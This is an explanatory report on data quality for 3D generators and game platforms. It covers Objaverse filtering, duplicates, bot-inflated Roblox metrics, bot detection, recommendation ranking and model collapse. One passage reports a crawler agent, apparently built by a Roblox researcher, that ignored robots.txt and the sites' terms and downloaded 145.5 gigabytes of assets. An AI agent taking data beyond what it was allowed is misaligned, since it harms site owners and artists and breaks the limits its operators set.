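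GT23D-Bench's filter checks rendered pictures for fragments and rejects an object if isolated pieces smaller than 10 pixels together cover more than 1% of its area. An object that fills 40,000 pixels would fail with 45 loose specks of 9 pixels each. A well-made cherry tree with falling petals might also fail. Cube's developers instead delete small disconnected pieces from what the model generates.

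### Colour, size and direction

A missing texture leaves an object plain grey. Cube's shape tokens contain no colour, so a missing texture cannot affect them directly, but it can affect the captions, which are generated from pictures. A captioning model might describe a grey apple as a stone ball. Generators that learn colour along with shape could also learn that apples are grey. Transparent parts can also cause errors in generators that work from flat pictures, which may paint the driver and seats onto a car's windows.

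Scale matters most for models that place objects in a world. *AmaraSpatial-10K* (2026), a dataset meant for such models, uses a language model to estimate the normal size range for each kind of object. The software then accepts anything from a third of the lower limit to three times the upper one. If the estimate for doors is 1.9 to 2.2 metres, the software accepts doors from 0.63 metres to 6.6 metres, about the height of a two-storey house. Even with these wide limits, 4.0% of candidates failed on size, compared with 3.1% for broken geometry and 1.5% for facing the wrong way.

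Uploaded objects also differ in which way is up and which side is the front. Wang and colleagues at Meta found many meshes upside down or on their sides. Their software renders each object from four directions, predicts its orientation from each picture and takes a majority vote, and a vision-language model checks the doubtful cases. They removed about 2% of objects because they were not upright, and turned the rest to face forward. *Seed3D 1.0* (2025), which generates objects for simulations, also standardises orientation, because differences in pose significantly affect what a model learns.

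### Misleading names

A text-to-3D generator learns from pairs of shapes and captions, so a wrong caption teaches it to associate words with the wrong shape. Sketchfab's uploaders supply a name, a description, tags of their choice and one of 18 broad categories. Deitke and colleagues found this information too noisy for many uses. To get objects with reliable categories, they collected up to 500 candidates for each of more than a thousand categories, and crowdworkers checked all 250,000 candidates. About 47,000 objects received a single confirmed category.

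The candidate objects included some that looked right but had no useful name, and others that looked odd but were named accurately. Captions written from pictures, like Cube's, help with the first kind but can replace accurate names with wrong ones in the second. For example, if a biologist uploads a carefully modelled water bear under its proper name, a captioning model may call it a caterpillar, and the generator's training data loses a rare correct label.

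GT23D-Bench filters out mismatches instead. It discards the 20% of objects that score lowest on CLIP, a network that measures how well a text fits a picture, and also the bottom 30% by aesthetic score. Because these percentages are fixed, the filters remove the same share of objects regardless of the dataset's quality.

### Duplicates, copies and adult material

A popular free object turns up in a dataset again and again, under different names and from different accounts. Training minimises an average error over all the records, which amounts to

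(1/N) Σᵢ nᵢ ℓᵢ,

where ℓᵢ is the model's error on the distinct object i, nᵢ is the number of copies of it, and N is the total number of records. An object with 200 copies therefore has 200 times the weight of an object with one. Suppose that a dataset contains 1,000 doors, 200 of which are copies of the same dungeon door. One training example in five for the word "door" shows that door. After the developer removes the copies, it is one in 801.

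Developers disagree about what counts as a duplicate. *LightGenBench* (2026), a benchmark about glowing objects that draws on 858,000 Sketchfab models, treats two objects as duplicates only if their shape, base colour and emitted light are all the same, so it would keep both a red door and a blue one of the same shape. Seed3D's developers compare geometry. Meta's team uses metadata and vertex counts to find variants with only small differences in shape or colour, and keeps the one with the largest file. The AmaraSpatial team deliberately keeps near-duplicates as variations in style, though it found only 11 among 10,049 objects. The right rule depends on what the model learns. A repainted door provides new information to a generator that learns colour, but it is an exact repeat for a model that learns only shape.

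Overrepresented objects can skew a model's output even without any copying. Deitke and colleagues noticed that swords are far more common in Objaverse than in real life. A generator trained on it would be trained on many more swords than, say, bread knives, so it might add a hilt and a crossguard to a vaguely described blade.

Some duplicates may come from commercial games. In *Ethical issue(s)*, a discussion on the dataset-sharing site Hugging Face, users alleged that people had extracted models from well-known games and uploaded them to Sketchfab, and that Objaverse then included them. They also objected that artists had not given permission. Another user replied that each object's licence is in its metadata, but this does not answer the complaint about copied games, since a person who uploads somebody else's work can attach any licence to it. Quality filters are unlikely to help either.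 They would tend to keep a dragon copied from a professional studio's game over a beginner's original one, because the copy will usually score higher.

Objaverse excludes models marked as restricted for adult or objectionable content, but an unmarked adult model still enters the training set. A captioning model may then describe it in ordinary words such as "a standing woman", and a later request in those words could produce adult content the user did not ask for.

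### What selecting better objects changed

Lin, Bright and colleagues (2025), in *Objaverse++*, tested whether a generator benefits from a cleaner part of Objaverse. They consulted artists, worked out their criteria on 1,000 objects, and then had trained annotators grade 10,000 objects chosen at random:

- **Low:** the file is corrupt, or nobody can tell what the object is
- **Medium:** the object is recognisable but lacks basic texture and colour
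- **High:** it is recognisable and has some detail in its materials and colours
- **Superior:** it has professional textures and would fit into a game

The annotators also marked scenes, transparent parts, objects that were a single colour by mistake, groups of separate objects, and figures such as people. A second set of annotators checked a sample from each batch.

The team then trained a classifier to label the rest. It uses 40 pictures of each object and some metadata, including the number of views and likes on Sketchfab, so an object's popularity can affect its grade. The classifier matched the annotators' grade on 59% of 1,971 test objects, or 82% if confusing two of the grades counts as correct. Its accuracy on the yes-or-no labels was higher, from 86% to 94%.

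For the main experiment, Lin and colleagues drew 100,000 objects at random and used the labels to select about 50,000 of them, keeping those with a high or superior grade and dropping scenes, objects with any transparent part and objects in a single colour. They trained the same small model from scratch on each set. The model turns a picture into a 3D object, so the experiment does not test captions. Training took about nine hours on the full set and six on the selected one.

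Forty-seven people compared the two models' results for ten pictures. On average, 52% preferred the model trained on selected objects, 28% preferred the other and 20% had no preference, giving the first model 83.5% more votes. Much of this lead comes from one picture, of a girl, for which 96% chose the first model's result and nobody chose the other. Without that picture, the first model has about 50% more votes. It won eight of the ten comparisons. If the two models were equally good, it would win at least eight about 5% of the time.

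The team's geometric measure, the Chamfer distance, is weaker evidence. It averages how far points on one shape are from the nearest points on another. The selected set did better on seven of the ten pictures. But the reference shapes came from a ready-made model trained on all of Objaverse, unfiltered, so the measure shows how closely a shape matches that model's output rather than whether the shape is correct.

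It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from better quality. The classifier had marked 40.55% of the 100,000 objects as scenes, and the team dropped them all, so scenes made up about 40,000 of the roughly 50,000 discarded objects. Only about 10,000 were removed solely for low grades, single colours or transparency. A model that generates single objects may have improved mainly because it no longer trained on whole streets and rooms.

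Lin and colleagues checked that the selected set's smaller size did not explain the faster training. With 50,000 random objects, the model's error fell about as slowly as with the full 100,000. It fell much faster with the selected objects, and faster still with only superior ones. However, cleaner objects may simply be easier to predict, and the people in the study did not rate the model trained on 50,000 random objects.

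Filtering by automatic labels can also let through far more unsuitable objects than the labels' accuracy suggests. *RoboRefer* (2025), a project on helping robots find objects from descriptions, selected Objaverse objects by category and by existing labels for quality, orientation and colour. More than 9,000 passed, but because the labels were unreliable, the team checked them all by hand against the same rules and kept a little over 3,000.

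### How Cube's developers filtered their data

The *Cube* paper describes no filter for quality, duplicates or adult material. Roblox may have applied its general duplicate and safety filters to Cube without mentioning them. Nothing published shows how many objects any such filters removed.

Meta's results suggest what a filter might have found. Wang and colleagues at Meta started from licensed collections, which one might expect to be cleaner than free uploads. They first removed duplicates and meshes with extremely few or many polygons, which made up about 30% of the objects. They then used a vision-language model to remove roughly another 30%, including objects with visible faults or a geometry score of 2 or less out of 10 (about 20%), scans (about 4%), and objects surrounded by a background such as a painted sky.

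Roblox was more selective about training data in its later work. In *CubePart*, Zhu, Deng and colleagues (2026) describe a generator that builds objects from separate named parts. They first trained it on 745,000 proprietary objects and about 4 million synthetic ones, then fine-tuned it on 462,000 objects with about 2 million labelled parts. Their appendix gives the instructions for an AI quality filter that rejects torn meshes, scans and objects without volume. A part missing from an upload matters more for CubePart than it did for Cube, because a script that turns four wheels needs four separate wheels.

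### The Open3DLab crawler

In October 2026, Open3DLab noticed a crawler, a program that visits web pages automatically, sending large numbers of requests to its site and its sister sites SFMLab and SmutBase. The crawler first read through 18,926 projects in 34 hours, according to TecnoAndroid's *Roblox accusato*. It mapped almost every project and downloaded complete copies of 1,027 files from 712 of them, 145.5 gigabytes in total, according to Tom's Hardware's *Open3DLab accuses Roblox of downloading 145GB of 3D assets for AI training*. Open3DLab thinks limits on its free download servers did the most to slow the crawler.

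The crawler identified itself with a reference to research on a 3D foundation model and an email address at roblox.com. Open3DLab matched the address to a researcher named in the *Cube* paper but withheld the name. The crawler opened robots.txt, the file listing what automated programs may visit on a website, and then violated its restrictions. The sites' terms forbid scraping, and some projects' licences ruled out commercial use.

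Roblox at first did not respond to Open3DLab's questions. It later acknowledged that an agent one of its researchers had built to collect public 3D resources had taken items from Open3DLab by mistake, TecnoAndroid reported. A spokesperson said the company had withdrawn the agent and had not used the data for anything, including training. Open3DLab has no proof to the contrary.

The reports give different dates for the crawl. In the earlier TecnoAndroid report, staff noticed the crawler on 18 October and blocked it the next morning. More attempts followed on 19 October, during office hours, with a pause around lunchtime, and the last came on 20 October. The later report dates the crawl to 15 and 16 October. Both could be right if the crawler mapped the sites first and staff noticed only the downloads, but according to the earlier report, staff detected the scraping on the day it happened.

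The two reports also count adult projects differently. Both give 364 files from 224 projects on SmutBase, which hosts only adult material. The earlier report adds 345 adult projects from SFMLab, which would make 569 of the 712 projects adult, or 80%. The later report gives 345 as the total for both sites, or 48%. The totals for the whole download fit either count. SmutBase alone accounts for 31% of the projects.

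Open3DLab does not think Roblox was looking for adult content. The crawler did not distinguish adult content from other files, even though one of the sites hosted only adult content and another labeled its adult projects. Anyone training a model on such a collection for a platform used by children would have needed to recover those labels from the original pages or reclassify every file. A thousand files would probably have affected a model's output only on unusual requests, for which it has few other examples.

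### A false tower and false beaches

Map errors can affect a virtual world even when no 3D object is faulty. OpenStreetMap is a free map of the world that volunteers edit, and games and other software copy its data. When Microsoft Flight Simulator came out in August 2020, players found a 212-storey tower in a low-rise suburb of Melbourne. They traced it to a volunteer who had entered 212 storeys for a building instead of 2. Another volunteer had already corrected the map, but the game used an older copy and generated the tower from the wrong number.

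In 2024, some Pokémon Go players drew beaches in OpenStreetMap where none existed, hoping to catch a creature called Wiglett nearby. Niantic, which then ran the game, had tied some creatures to particular surroundings, and Wiglett appeared on beaches. The game took its information about the surroundings from OpenStreetMap. Other OpenStreetMap volunteers found the false edits and began removing them.

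A simple check would have caught the tower, because no building in the world has 212 storeys and the neighbouring buildings had one or two. The person who made the mistake also had no reason to repeat it. False beaches are harder to catch, because maps normally contain beaches and each false one could have a believable size and shape. To find them, editors have to compare them with satellite pictures or the coastline, or look at the same person's other edits. If editors start rejecting beaches far from the sea, a player who wants a Wiglett can draw a beach beside a lake.

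The players wanted to change a game, and there is no sign that they meant to influence a trained model, so the beaches do not meet the definition of data poisoning. But a developer who trained a scene generator on the same map would still have received the false beaches, and the generator might have learned to put sand beside car parks. Correcting OpenStreetMap would not repair a model already trained on an older copy, just as it did not remove the tower from the game.

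Niantic also collected 3D data directly from its players. Pokémon Go offered rewards for walking around a landmark and filming it with a phone, and in November 2024 the company announced that it was using such scans to build a large model of real places. The spatial business has since become a separate company, Niantic Spatial. Rewards encourage players to film but don't ensure that they film the landmark, since a player in a hurry could film the pavement instead.

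Niantic required several usable scans of a place before its positioning service would work there. This offers some protection, because software that combines scans has to find the same points in more than one of them, and a clip of the pavement will not line up with clips of a statue. But agreement between scans shows only that people filmed the same thing. If several players film a market stall on the same weekend, their scans will match but will be out of date once the stall is taken down.

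## How do bots and fake accounts mislead a platform's analytics?

Bots and fake accounts appear in the same records as ordinary players. Platforms count accounts and minutes played, which their servers can record, but they can only infer whether a person is at the keyboard or whether the same person was using a different account an hour ago. Some bots are characters that a player leaves idle in a game, others are scripts that repeat a task, and one operator may run dozens of accounts at once.

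### What the usual measures count

According to Roblox's *Form 10-Q* (2025), a quarterly report to investors, a daily active user is a registered account that logs in and visits on a given day, so someone who plays on three accounts counts as three users. "Hours engaged" is the total length of all sessions, including time in games, chat, avatar editing and Studio. It also includes some time when users are inactive, because the tracking software cannot exclude all of it. Roblox says no independent party has validated its figures.

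Between July and September 2026, Roblox averaged 138 million daily active users, who spent nearly 34 billion hours on the platform. Qazinform's *Less playtime, more revenue* (2026) puts this at about 2 hours and 40 minutes per user per day.

| Measure | What it counts | How fake activity distorts it |
|---|---|---|
| Daily active users | accounts that log in | one person's ten accounts count as ten users |
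| Hours | the length of all sessions | an idle character adds as much time as an absorbed player |
| Visits | the times an account joins a game | a script can join and leave all day |
| Retention | the share of new accounts that come back later | scripted accounts return on schedule; throwaway accounts never return |
| Ratings | votes for or against a game | a group, or one person with many accounts, can outvote ordinary players |

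Bots can raise or lower measured retention. Suppose that 200 of a game's 1,000 new players return after a week, a rate of 20%. If 100 bots also join and log in every day, the rate rises to 300 out of 1,100, or 27%. If the 100 extra accounts instead each post one scam message and never return, the rate falls to 18%.

Ratings can swing further because often only a small share of players vote. A game with 90 upvotes and 60 downvotes has an approval rate of 60%. A hundred coordinated votes would raise that to 76% or cut it to 36%. If the voters are all real people with one account each, such as fans of a rival game, a search for bots would find nothing.

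### Two hundred idle bots

Suppose a game records 10,000 real sessions averaging 12 minutes, plus 200 sessions in which bots idle for 600 minutes each. Bots account for only about 2% of sessions but half of the recorded time, because each group contributes 120,000 minutes (10,000 × 12 and 200 × 600). The bot sessions raise the mean session length from 12 minutes to about 23.5 (240,000 / 10,200).

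If a developer trained a model of player behaviour on randomly chosen hours of play, half the data would come from characters standing still. The model might learn to stand idle, as OpenAI's Minecraft agents tended to do after training on recordings that included real players' pauses.

The median, the length of the middle session when all are sorted by length, hardly changes. With the bots included, the middle session ranks 51% of the way up the list of real sessions instead of 50%. This makes the median a better guide to a typical visit, but using it doesn't remove the bots' hours from the training data. To do that, the developer has to change how the data is sampled.

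| Method | Mean session | Bots' share of sampled data |
|---|---|---|
| Full sessions, sampled by the hour | 23.5 minutes | 50% |
| Sessions cut off at 60 minutes, sampled by the hour | 12.9 minutes | 9% |
| The same amount of data from every account | not affected | 2% |

The second row assumes that no real session lasts longer than an hour, and the third assumes that every session belongs to a different account. But a cap also cuts the sessions of the most devoted players, and equal sampling gives those players no more weight than someone who left after a minute. They may be the only ones who have reached the game's later levels.

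Bot operators can get around both methods. If each bot logs out and back in every hour, the 200 long sessions become 2,000 sessions of 60 minutes, and the cap removes nothing. The developer would have to cap each account's daily total instead. If the operator then spreads the same play over 2,000 accounts, a sixth of the data comes from bots even with equal sampling.

Idle bots can also distort tests that compare a new version of a platform with the old one. Suppose a developer randomly assigns the example's sessions to the two versions, and 110 bots land in one group and 90 in the other. With 5,000 real sessions in each group, the means are 24.7 and 22.4 minutes. The new version appears to have lengthened or shortened sessions by about 10%, depending on which group received it, although no real player behaved differently. Random assignment produces a split at least this uneven in about 18%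 of such tests.

### Hindenburg's allegations against Roblox

In October 2024, the investment firm Hindenburg Research alleged in its report *Roblox* that the company had misled investors by overstating the number of people on its platform by 25% to 42% or more, and the hours they spent there by more than 100%. Hindenburg disclosed in the report that it had taken a short position in Roblox, which meant it would profit if the share price fell. Roblox's shares fell by as much as 9% during trading (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024, *Bombshell report claims Roblox is ‘pedophile hellscape’*).

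The estimate of how many real people use Roblox comes mainly from interviews with unnamed former employees. One, a data scientist, thought the count would be 20% to 30% lower without duplicate accounts, which would make the reported number 25% to 43% too high. The former employees said that analysts removed duplicates from the figures they used internally, which they called "de-alting" after players' "alt" (alternate) accounts, while the finance department gave investors the higher count. In 2023, Roblox told the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, that it was "unable to identify if a user has multiple accounts" and so could not accurately estimate the duplicates. The interviews suggest that Roblox had a better idea of the number than it published, but they don't prove that its statement was false, since an internal estimate may have been rough.

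To check how long users spent on Roblox, Hindenburg hired a consultant to collect data from its game servers between 14 and 24 June 2024. The software monitored about 7,200 games and recorded which accounts were present at each check. It checked the 50 most popular games every 41 seconds on average, and those outside the top 1,000 every 21.5 minutes. It found an average of 30.4 million accounts a day, which spent about 22 minutes each in games. Roblox had reported 2.4 hours per user for 2023.

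The gap is too large for bots alone to explain. The consultant's accounts amounted to 38% of the 79.5 million daily users that Roblox reported for that quarter, but their 11.3 million hours a day were only about 6% of the hours implied by an average of 2.4 per user. The monitoring probably missed a lot of play. It could not measure a session detected only once, and it missed the minutes before the first detection and after the last. Roblox's figure also includes activity outside games, though a former engineer told Hindenburg that about 90% of activity took place in them. Hindenburg thought the true average was probably 1 to 1.2 hours at best, rather than 22 minutes. That range is similar to what surveys found for other games and apps, and inflating 1.2 hours by "100%" gives Roblox's 2.4.

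The distribution of play is the most useful result for judging bots. About 305,000 accounts, 0.63% of those the software detected, stayed on a server for at least 4.8 hours and accounted for about 26% of the hours. This real data shows the same pattern as the example of the 200 idle bots, though less extreme. Some of these accounts may belong to real players, since a teenager can play for five hours on a Saturday. If they were all bots, removing them would cut the average from about 22 minutes to 17, so they would have inflated it by about a third.

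Hindenburg also found sessions of more than 24 hours, which are much stronger evidence that nobody was playing. Two accounts stayed for 50 hours in *Race Clicker*, a game with a mode for absent players. Players have reasons to stay connected while they are away. In *Southwest Florida*, characters earn a salary by the minute, and a video explained how players could avoid being disconnected by using a program that repeats small movements. A player of *Pet Simulator 99* described running ten accounts for three days to win a kind of virtual cat that sold on eBay for more than $275. Developers had a motive too, because Roblox based part of their pay on engagement.

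Roblox called the financial claims misleading and said the report came from short sellers with an agenda, GamesIndustry.biz reported. It also said that its filings had explained how it calculated the measures since it went public, according to Mi3. In the 2025 filing, for instance, Roblox warns that daily active users "are not a measure of unique individuals accessing Roblox". But this doesn't fully answer Hindenburg's complaint that executives called the same number "people". On a 2024 earnings call, chief executive David Baszucki referred to "77 million daily people".

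In February 2025, Bloomberg reported that the SEC had confirmed an active investigation involving Roblox. The SEC did not confirm what the investigation was about, so the report doesn't establish anything about Roblox's user figures. Roblox has continued to count accounts. In its 2025 filing, it acknowledged that people often use bots to create fraudulent accounts and make a particular developer's game look more popular than it is. It also warned that its reported hours may change as it gets better at detecting bots. A fall in reported hours could therefore mean that people are playing less or that Roblox has stopped counting some bot activity.

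### How developers detect game bots

The simplest bots repeat themselves, so a detector can look for repetition. It might count a character's actions in each five-minute period and write the counts as a list, such as (20 attacks, 10 items picked up, 0 messages). It can then compare two periods u and v by their cosine similarity,

u · v / (|u| |v|),

which is 1 when the actions occur in the same proportions and 0 when the periods have no actions in common. If a bot's next period is (19, 10, 1), the similarity is 0.999. If a person stops fighting to chat and the next period is (2, 1, 15), it is 0.15. A character whose similarity stays near 1 for hours is probably a bot. Lee, Woo and colleagues (2016) developed a detector on this principle in *You Are a Game Bot!* and tested it on three commercial online games. It needs little knowledge of a game's rules, but some games are repetitive for people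 as well.

Keyboard and mouse input can also help distinguish bots from people. People hold keys down for varying lengths of time and move the mouse along slightly curved paths, while a simple script may hold a key for exactly the same time on every press. In *Battle of Botcraft* (2009), Gianvecchio, Wu and colleagues recorded the input of 30 people and of bots playing *World of Warcraft*. Their neural network identified more than 99% of the bots' activity, usually within a minute, and flagged none of the people. But 30 people are too few to establish that false positives are rare. A detector that wrongly flagged 9% of players would still have about a 6% chance of flagging none of the 30.

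A third method is to analyze relationships between characters. Bots that collect virtual money for sale have to pass it on, so many of them may send their earnings to a single character and receive nothing in return. They may also play in the same small group for hours without talking. An operator can add random pauses to a script fairly easily, but the money still has to reach the buyer. The method doesn't help against bots that only inflate a game's popularity, since they have nothing to sell.

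Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2016), in *Multimodal Game Bot Detection Using User Behavioral Characteristics*, detected bots using both characters' actions and their interactions with other characters. They used 88 days of records from the online game *Aion*, covering 49,739 characters, of which the game's operator had identified 7,702 as bots. The method was 96.06% accurate, but labeling every character human would have been 84.5% accurate. If the method's accuracy applies to the whole dataset, it made about 1,960 mistakes. Its false positive rate was then at most 4.7%, which assumes that every mistake was a human flagged as a bot. Accuracy was measured against the operator's list, so any bot the operator had missed counted as a human.

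A low false positive rate can still produce many false alarms when bots are rare. Suppose that a detector catches 95% of bots and wrongly flags 1% of people. It would flag 190 bots and 100 real players among the example's 10,200 sessions, so about a third of its alarms would be wrong. Banning everyone it flagged would be unfair to the 100 real players. Leaving the flagged sessions out of a training set would do less harm, because it would remove almost all of the bots and only 1% of the real sessions. But the real sessions lost would tend to come from people who play in unusual ways, such as those who practise one jump for hours or use software that presses keys for them because of a disability.

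These results come from tests on older, scripted bots. An agent like OpenAI's, which learned Minecraft by imitating recordings of people, may also reproduce some human pauses and variety. High accuracy against scripts in 2009 or 2016 is therefore weak evidence that the same tests would catch such agents.

### From popularity to training data

Bots can affect a dataset even if a developer later removes every record they left. Suppose a platform has two equally good games, A and B. It makes 10,000 recommendations a day, divides them between the games in proportion to each game's recorded hours on the previous day, and gets one hour of real play for every five recommendations. On the first day, each game gets 5,000 recommendations and 1,000 real hours. Then someone adds 500 bot hours a day to game A.

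| Day | Recommendations, A / B | Real hours, A / B | Recorded hours, A / B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 / 5,000 | 1,000 / 1,000 | 1,500 / 1,000 |
| 2 | 6,000 / 4,000 | 1,200 / 800 | 1,700 / 800 |
| 3 | 6,800 / 3,200 | 1,360 / 640 | 1,860 / 640 |
| 4 (bots gone) | 7,440 / 2,560 | 1,488 / 512 | 1,488 / 512 |

After the bots leave, game A keeps almost three-quarters of the recommendations because real people now play it more. Every record from day 4 is genuine, so a bot filter would keep them all. Yet a model trained on that day's play would get nearly three times as much data from A as from B. Real recommendation systems are more complicated and adapt to each player's tastes, which can weaken the effect.

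Popularity can influence training data at several points. Popular games produce more records, platforms have more reason to keep them online, and developers may choose well-known items on the assumption that they are better. The Objaverse++ classifier used an object's views and likes on Sketchfab when grading its quality, so fake likes could in principle have helped a poor object into the selected set. On Roblox, the ten most popular games accounted for about 20% of hours in the second quarter of 2026, down from 30% three years earlier, according to Roblox (2026). A dataset sampled in proportion to hours played would therefore take about a fifth of its data from ten games, even without bots. None of these figures measures how fake popularity distorts training data, which is an inference from how these systems work.

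One creator, replying to Ciancutti in *Boost Your Discovery by Building Games People Want to Play*, complained that games with the most exposure collect more data, get more recommendations and crowd out the rest.

### Is long-term retention harder to fake?

In 2026, Roblox changed how it chooses the games it recommends on each player's home page. Its system had relied on what players did within seven days. Roblox's *Optimizing Discovery* (2026) reports that, in tests, giving too much weight to early activity could favour games with exciting thumbnails that players soon abandoned. The new version tracks players over the first day, days 2 to 7, and days 8 to 28. For each period it measures playing time, days played, sessions that meet a quality standard, days spent playing with friends, days with a purchase, and how much Robux (the platform's currency) players spend. Roblox began introducing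 the changes in April and announced them to creators in June.

The play-through rate is the percentage of players who join a game after seeing its icon among the recommendations. The first-play bounce rate is the percentage of a game's first-time players who leave almost at once, typically within 30 to 90 seconds.

The longer period makes some manipulation harder. An operator who used to run bots for one week now has to run them for four, which gives Roblox more time to detect them. The purchases also cost money. Developers whose bots bought items in their own games would get some of it back, but they would probably lose most of it, because Roblox paid creators only 23% of its bookings (roughly its sales) in the second quarter of 2026.

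The bigger obstacle for bot operators may be that each ranking measure counts only users who joined organically from the home page's recommendations, according to Roblox's *Recommended For You Algorithm Improvements That Better Value Long-Term Retention*. A bot that opens a game through a direct link therefore adds nothing to the game's ranking. Its operator has to wait until Roblox recommends the game to the bot's account.

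A script can easily return every day, however, so retention may be one of the easier things to fake once an operator has accounts that receive the right recommendations. Playing with friends is not much harder to fake. In the earlier version of this measure, Roblox counted joining a friend, accepting an invitation or using a private server, and bots can do all of these with each other. The rule also doesn't exclude real people who find a game on the home page and then leave their characters running overnight. Their playing time and daily visits look like loyalty, unless Roblox's standard for a good session filters them out.

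A competitor could sabotage a rival game's bounce rate with bots that accept the recommendation of the game and leave within seconds, which would make the game look disappointing. Crashes can have the same effect by accident. Creators replying to the announcement worried about players whose phones have too little memory and crash soon after they join, because the record may look as if the player lost interest.

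The new ranking is probably harder to fake cheaply, mainly because of the organic rule and the purchases. Roblox's tests found that it increased daily users and engagement, but bots can raise the same numbers, so those results do not show how well the ranking resists them. Roblox also accepted lower spending in the short term, because the change directs players to games that earn less per hour. In August, Chief Growth Officer John Ciancutti announced a further update, planned for late August or early September, under which games strong in both retention and spending could receive wider distribution. That would give purchases a larger role and make it harder for idle accounts that never spend to push a game to the top.

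## What happens when AI-generated uploads become training data?

On 28 July 2026, Roblox began testing Build, a tool in its phone app that turns a typed request into a basic game (Roblox (2026)). In about three months, more than 500,000 people in New Zealand, Singapore, Serbia and Thailand tried it and published over 70,000 games, according to the 29 October shareholder letter, summarised in volny.centrum.cz's *Roblox hlásí přes 70 tisíc her vytvořených pomocí AI*. Most had never used Studio. Creators publish an average of 15,000 games a day on Roblox, according to New Game Plus' *Chez Roblox, Build est un succès… pour l’instant*. At that rate, Build accounted for roughly 5% of new games while it was available in only four countries. Roblox plans to open it to the United States in December and to the rest of the world in 2027.

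Roblox shares new games for AI training by default, so a generator can end up training on objects made by an earlier version of itself or by another company's model.

### AI use and "AI slop"

In October, more than 80% of Roblox's top 100 games by hours played had been made with some use of AI (Takahashi, 2026, *Roblox says more than 80% of its top 100 games used AI*). That figure includes both games whose developers asked an assistant to fix one script and games that AI built almost entirely. Two games of the second kind, *Break and Steal an Egg* and *Huss Valley*, reached the top 20 by simultaneous players between July and September.

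A game made with AI can still take a lot of work. Roblox's chief creator officer, Vlad Loktev, said he had written over a thousand prompts for a game, because creators can't find out from a model what is fun (Olson, 2026, *A massive AI experiment is playing out in video games*). Creators also make low-effort games without AI. Nielsen and Chia (2026), in *Speculators Inside the Slop Factory*, interviewed 17 Roblox creators about "shovelware", games that people make quickly in the hope of making money.

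Like rates vary among AI-built games too. On the web-game service Playgama, games built with OpenAI's Astra received 65 likes per 1,000 plays and those built with Claude Opus received 39, according to PocketGamer.biz's *More than 80% of Roblox's top games now use AI*. The difference may come from the developers who choose each model rather than from the models, and the figures include no comparison with games made without AI.

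Roblox uses player retention as its test for "AI slop". When it announced Build, the company said that its retention-based recommendations exclude slop, and that Build's games would compete in the same ranking as all others. In a section on slop in its October letter, Roblox reported that games less than three months old made up about 40% of the 100 it showed most often in its weekly recommendations. It didn't say how many of those were AI-made, or how many of the 70,000 Build games had found regular players.

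Ranking games for players is different from collecting training data. A game that nobody plays may contain a good door, and a popular game may contain fifty copies of the same generated door. The number of files that creators upload to Roblox each day tripled in October, though the company did not say what share AI made.

### How rare cases disappear

Model collapse is the decline of generative models that train on the output of earlier models. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) divides it into an early stage, in which a model loses rare cases, and a late stage, in which its output has little variety and no longer resembles the original data.

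Suppose a generator has learned from 1,000 doors, one of which is a trapdoor, and reproduces the proportions perfectly. A developer generates 1,000 new doors and trains the next model on those alone. The chance that the new set contains no trapdoor is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. If that happens, the second model has no trapdoor to learn from, and neither does any later one. Sliding doors, which make up 10% of the original set, are unlikely to disappear soon, but their share rises or falls at random by about one percentage point per generation. After enough generations, chance alone will eliminate every type except one.

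This is sampling error, and it shrinks as the dataset grows. Shumailov and colleagues describe two further errors that would remain even with unlimited data. One arises when a model is too simple for what it has to represent. If it can only describe door heights with a single bell curve, and the data contains doll's-house doors and barn doors, it will generate many doors of a middling height that nobody built. The other arises when the training procedure introduces a bias. Each generation of models can pass its errors to the next.

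The team tested this with OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. They fine-tuned it on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia text, then had it write the next 64 tokens after each 64-token block in the collection. This produced an artificial dataset of the same size, on which they fine-tuned the next generation. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better. With no original text kept, perplexity on real test text rose from 20 to 28 over the generations. Performance declined only slightly when they mixed in a random 10% of the original text each time.

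OPT-125m scored 115 before any fine-tuning, so even the worse models had learned much of the task. Later generations produced more of the sentences that the first model was likely to produce, along with some that it would never have produced. The team generated text with beam search, which may explain part of the narrowing because it looks for the most probable continuation and so tends to leave out unusual wording.

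### Adding data instead of replacing it

That first experiment discarded everything except the latest model's output. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) compared this with keeping the original data and adding each model's output to it. They trained language models with 9 million to 125 million parameters on simple children's stories. Error rose with every generation when each new batch replaced the old data, but stayed level or fell when the batches accumulated.

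The accumulated datasets were larger, so the team also tried replacing the real stories with equally large sets of generated ones. The models still got worse, though more slowly.

A simple linear model makes it possible to calculate the difference. Each record has d input numbers x and a result y = x·w* + ε, where w* is the true relationship and ε is random noise with variance σ². The first model estimates w* from T real records. It then generates new results for the same inputs, with fresh noise, and the next model learns from those. If each batch replaces the last, the expected error of the nth model is

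σ²d / (T − d − 1) × n.

If the batches accumulate, it is

σ²d / (T − d − 1) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²).

If each new batch of data replaces the old data, each model keeps all of the previous model's error and adds a new error of the same size. If the batches accumulate instead, the nth batch makes up only 1/n of the records, so its noise shifts the estimate only 1/n as far. Because the measure squares the error, this factor becomes 1/n². The sum of these 1/n² terms never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, however many batches are added.

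The table gives the error as a multiple of the first model's. The middle column is for datasets that grow but contain only generated records.

| Generation | Latest output only | Growing, all generated | Real data plus all output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.28 | 1.46 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.93 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.19 | 1.63 |

The real data keeps the error bounded, since growing the dataset only slows the increase in error. But a bounded error can still be up to 64% higher than that of the first model, which was trained only on real data. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) also objects that accumulating too much synthetic data produces a worse model than training on the real data alone.

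Gerstgrasser and colleagues' own results for images were also less reassuring than those for text. They trained a small generator on photographs of faces. When each generation's output replaced the earlier training data, the generator ended up producing nearly the same face every time. When the output was added to the earlier data instead, the error still rose, but much more slowly, and the faces kept broad differences such as gender but seemed to lose glasses and accessories. The equivalent in a virtual world would be a generator that still makes both houses and castles but leaves out small details such as weathervanes.

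Dohmatob and colleagues reached a more pessimistic conclusion about mixed data. *Context Collapse* (2026) summarises their proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows. This doesn't contradict the bound, since an error that has stopped falling is still bounded. The dispute is partly about definitions. *Position* (2025), a paper on the debate, found eight definitions of "model collapse" in use.

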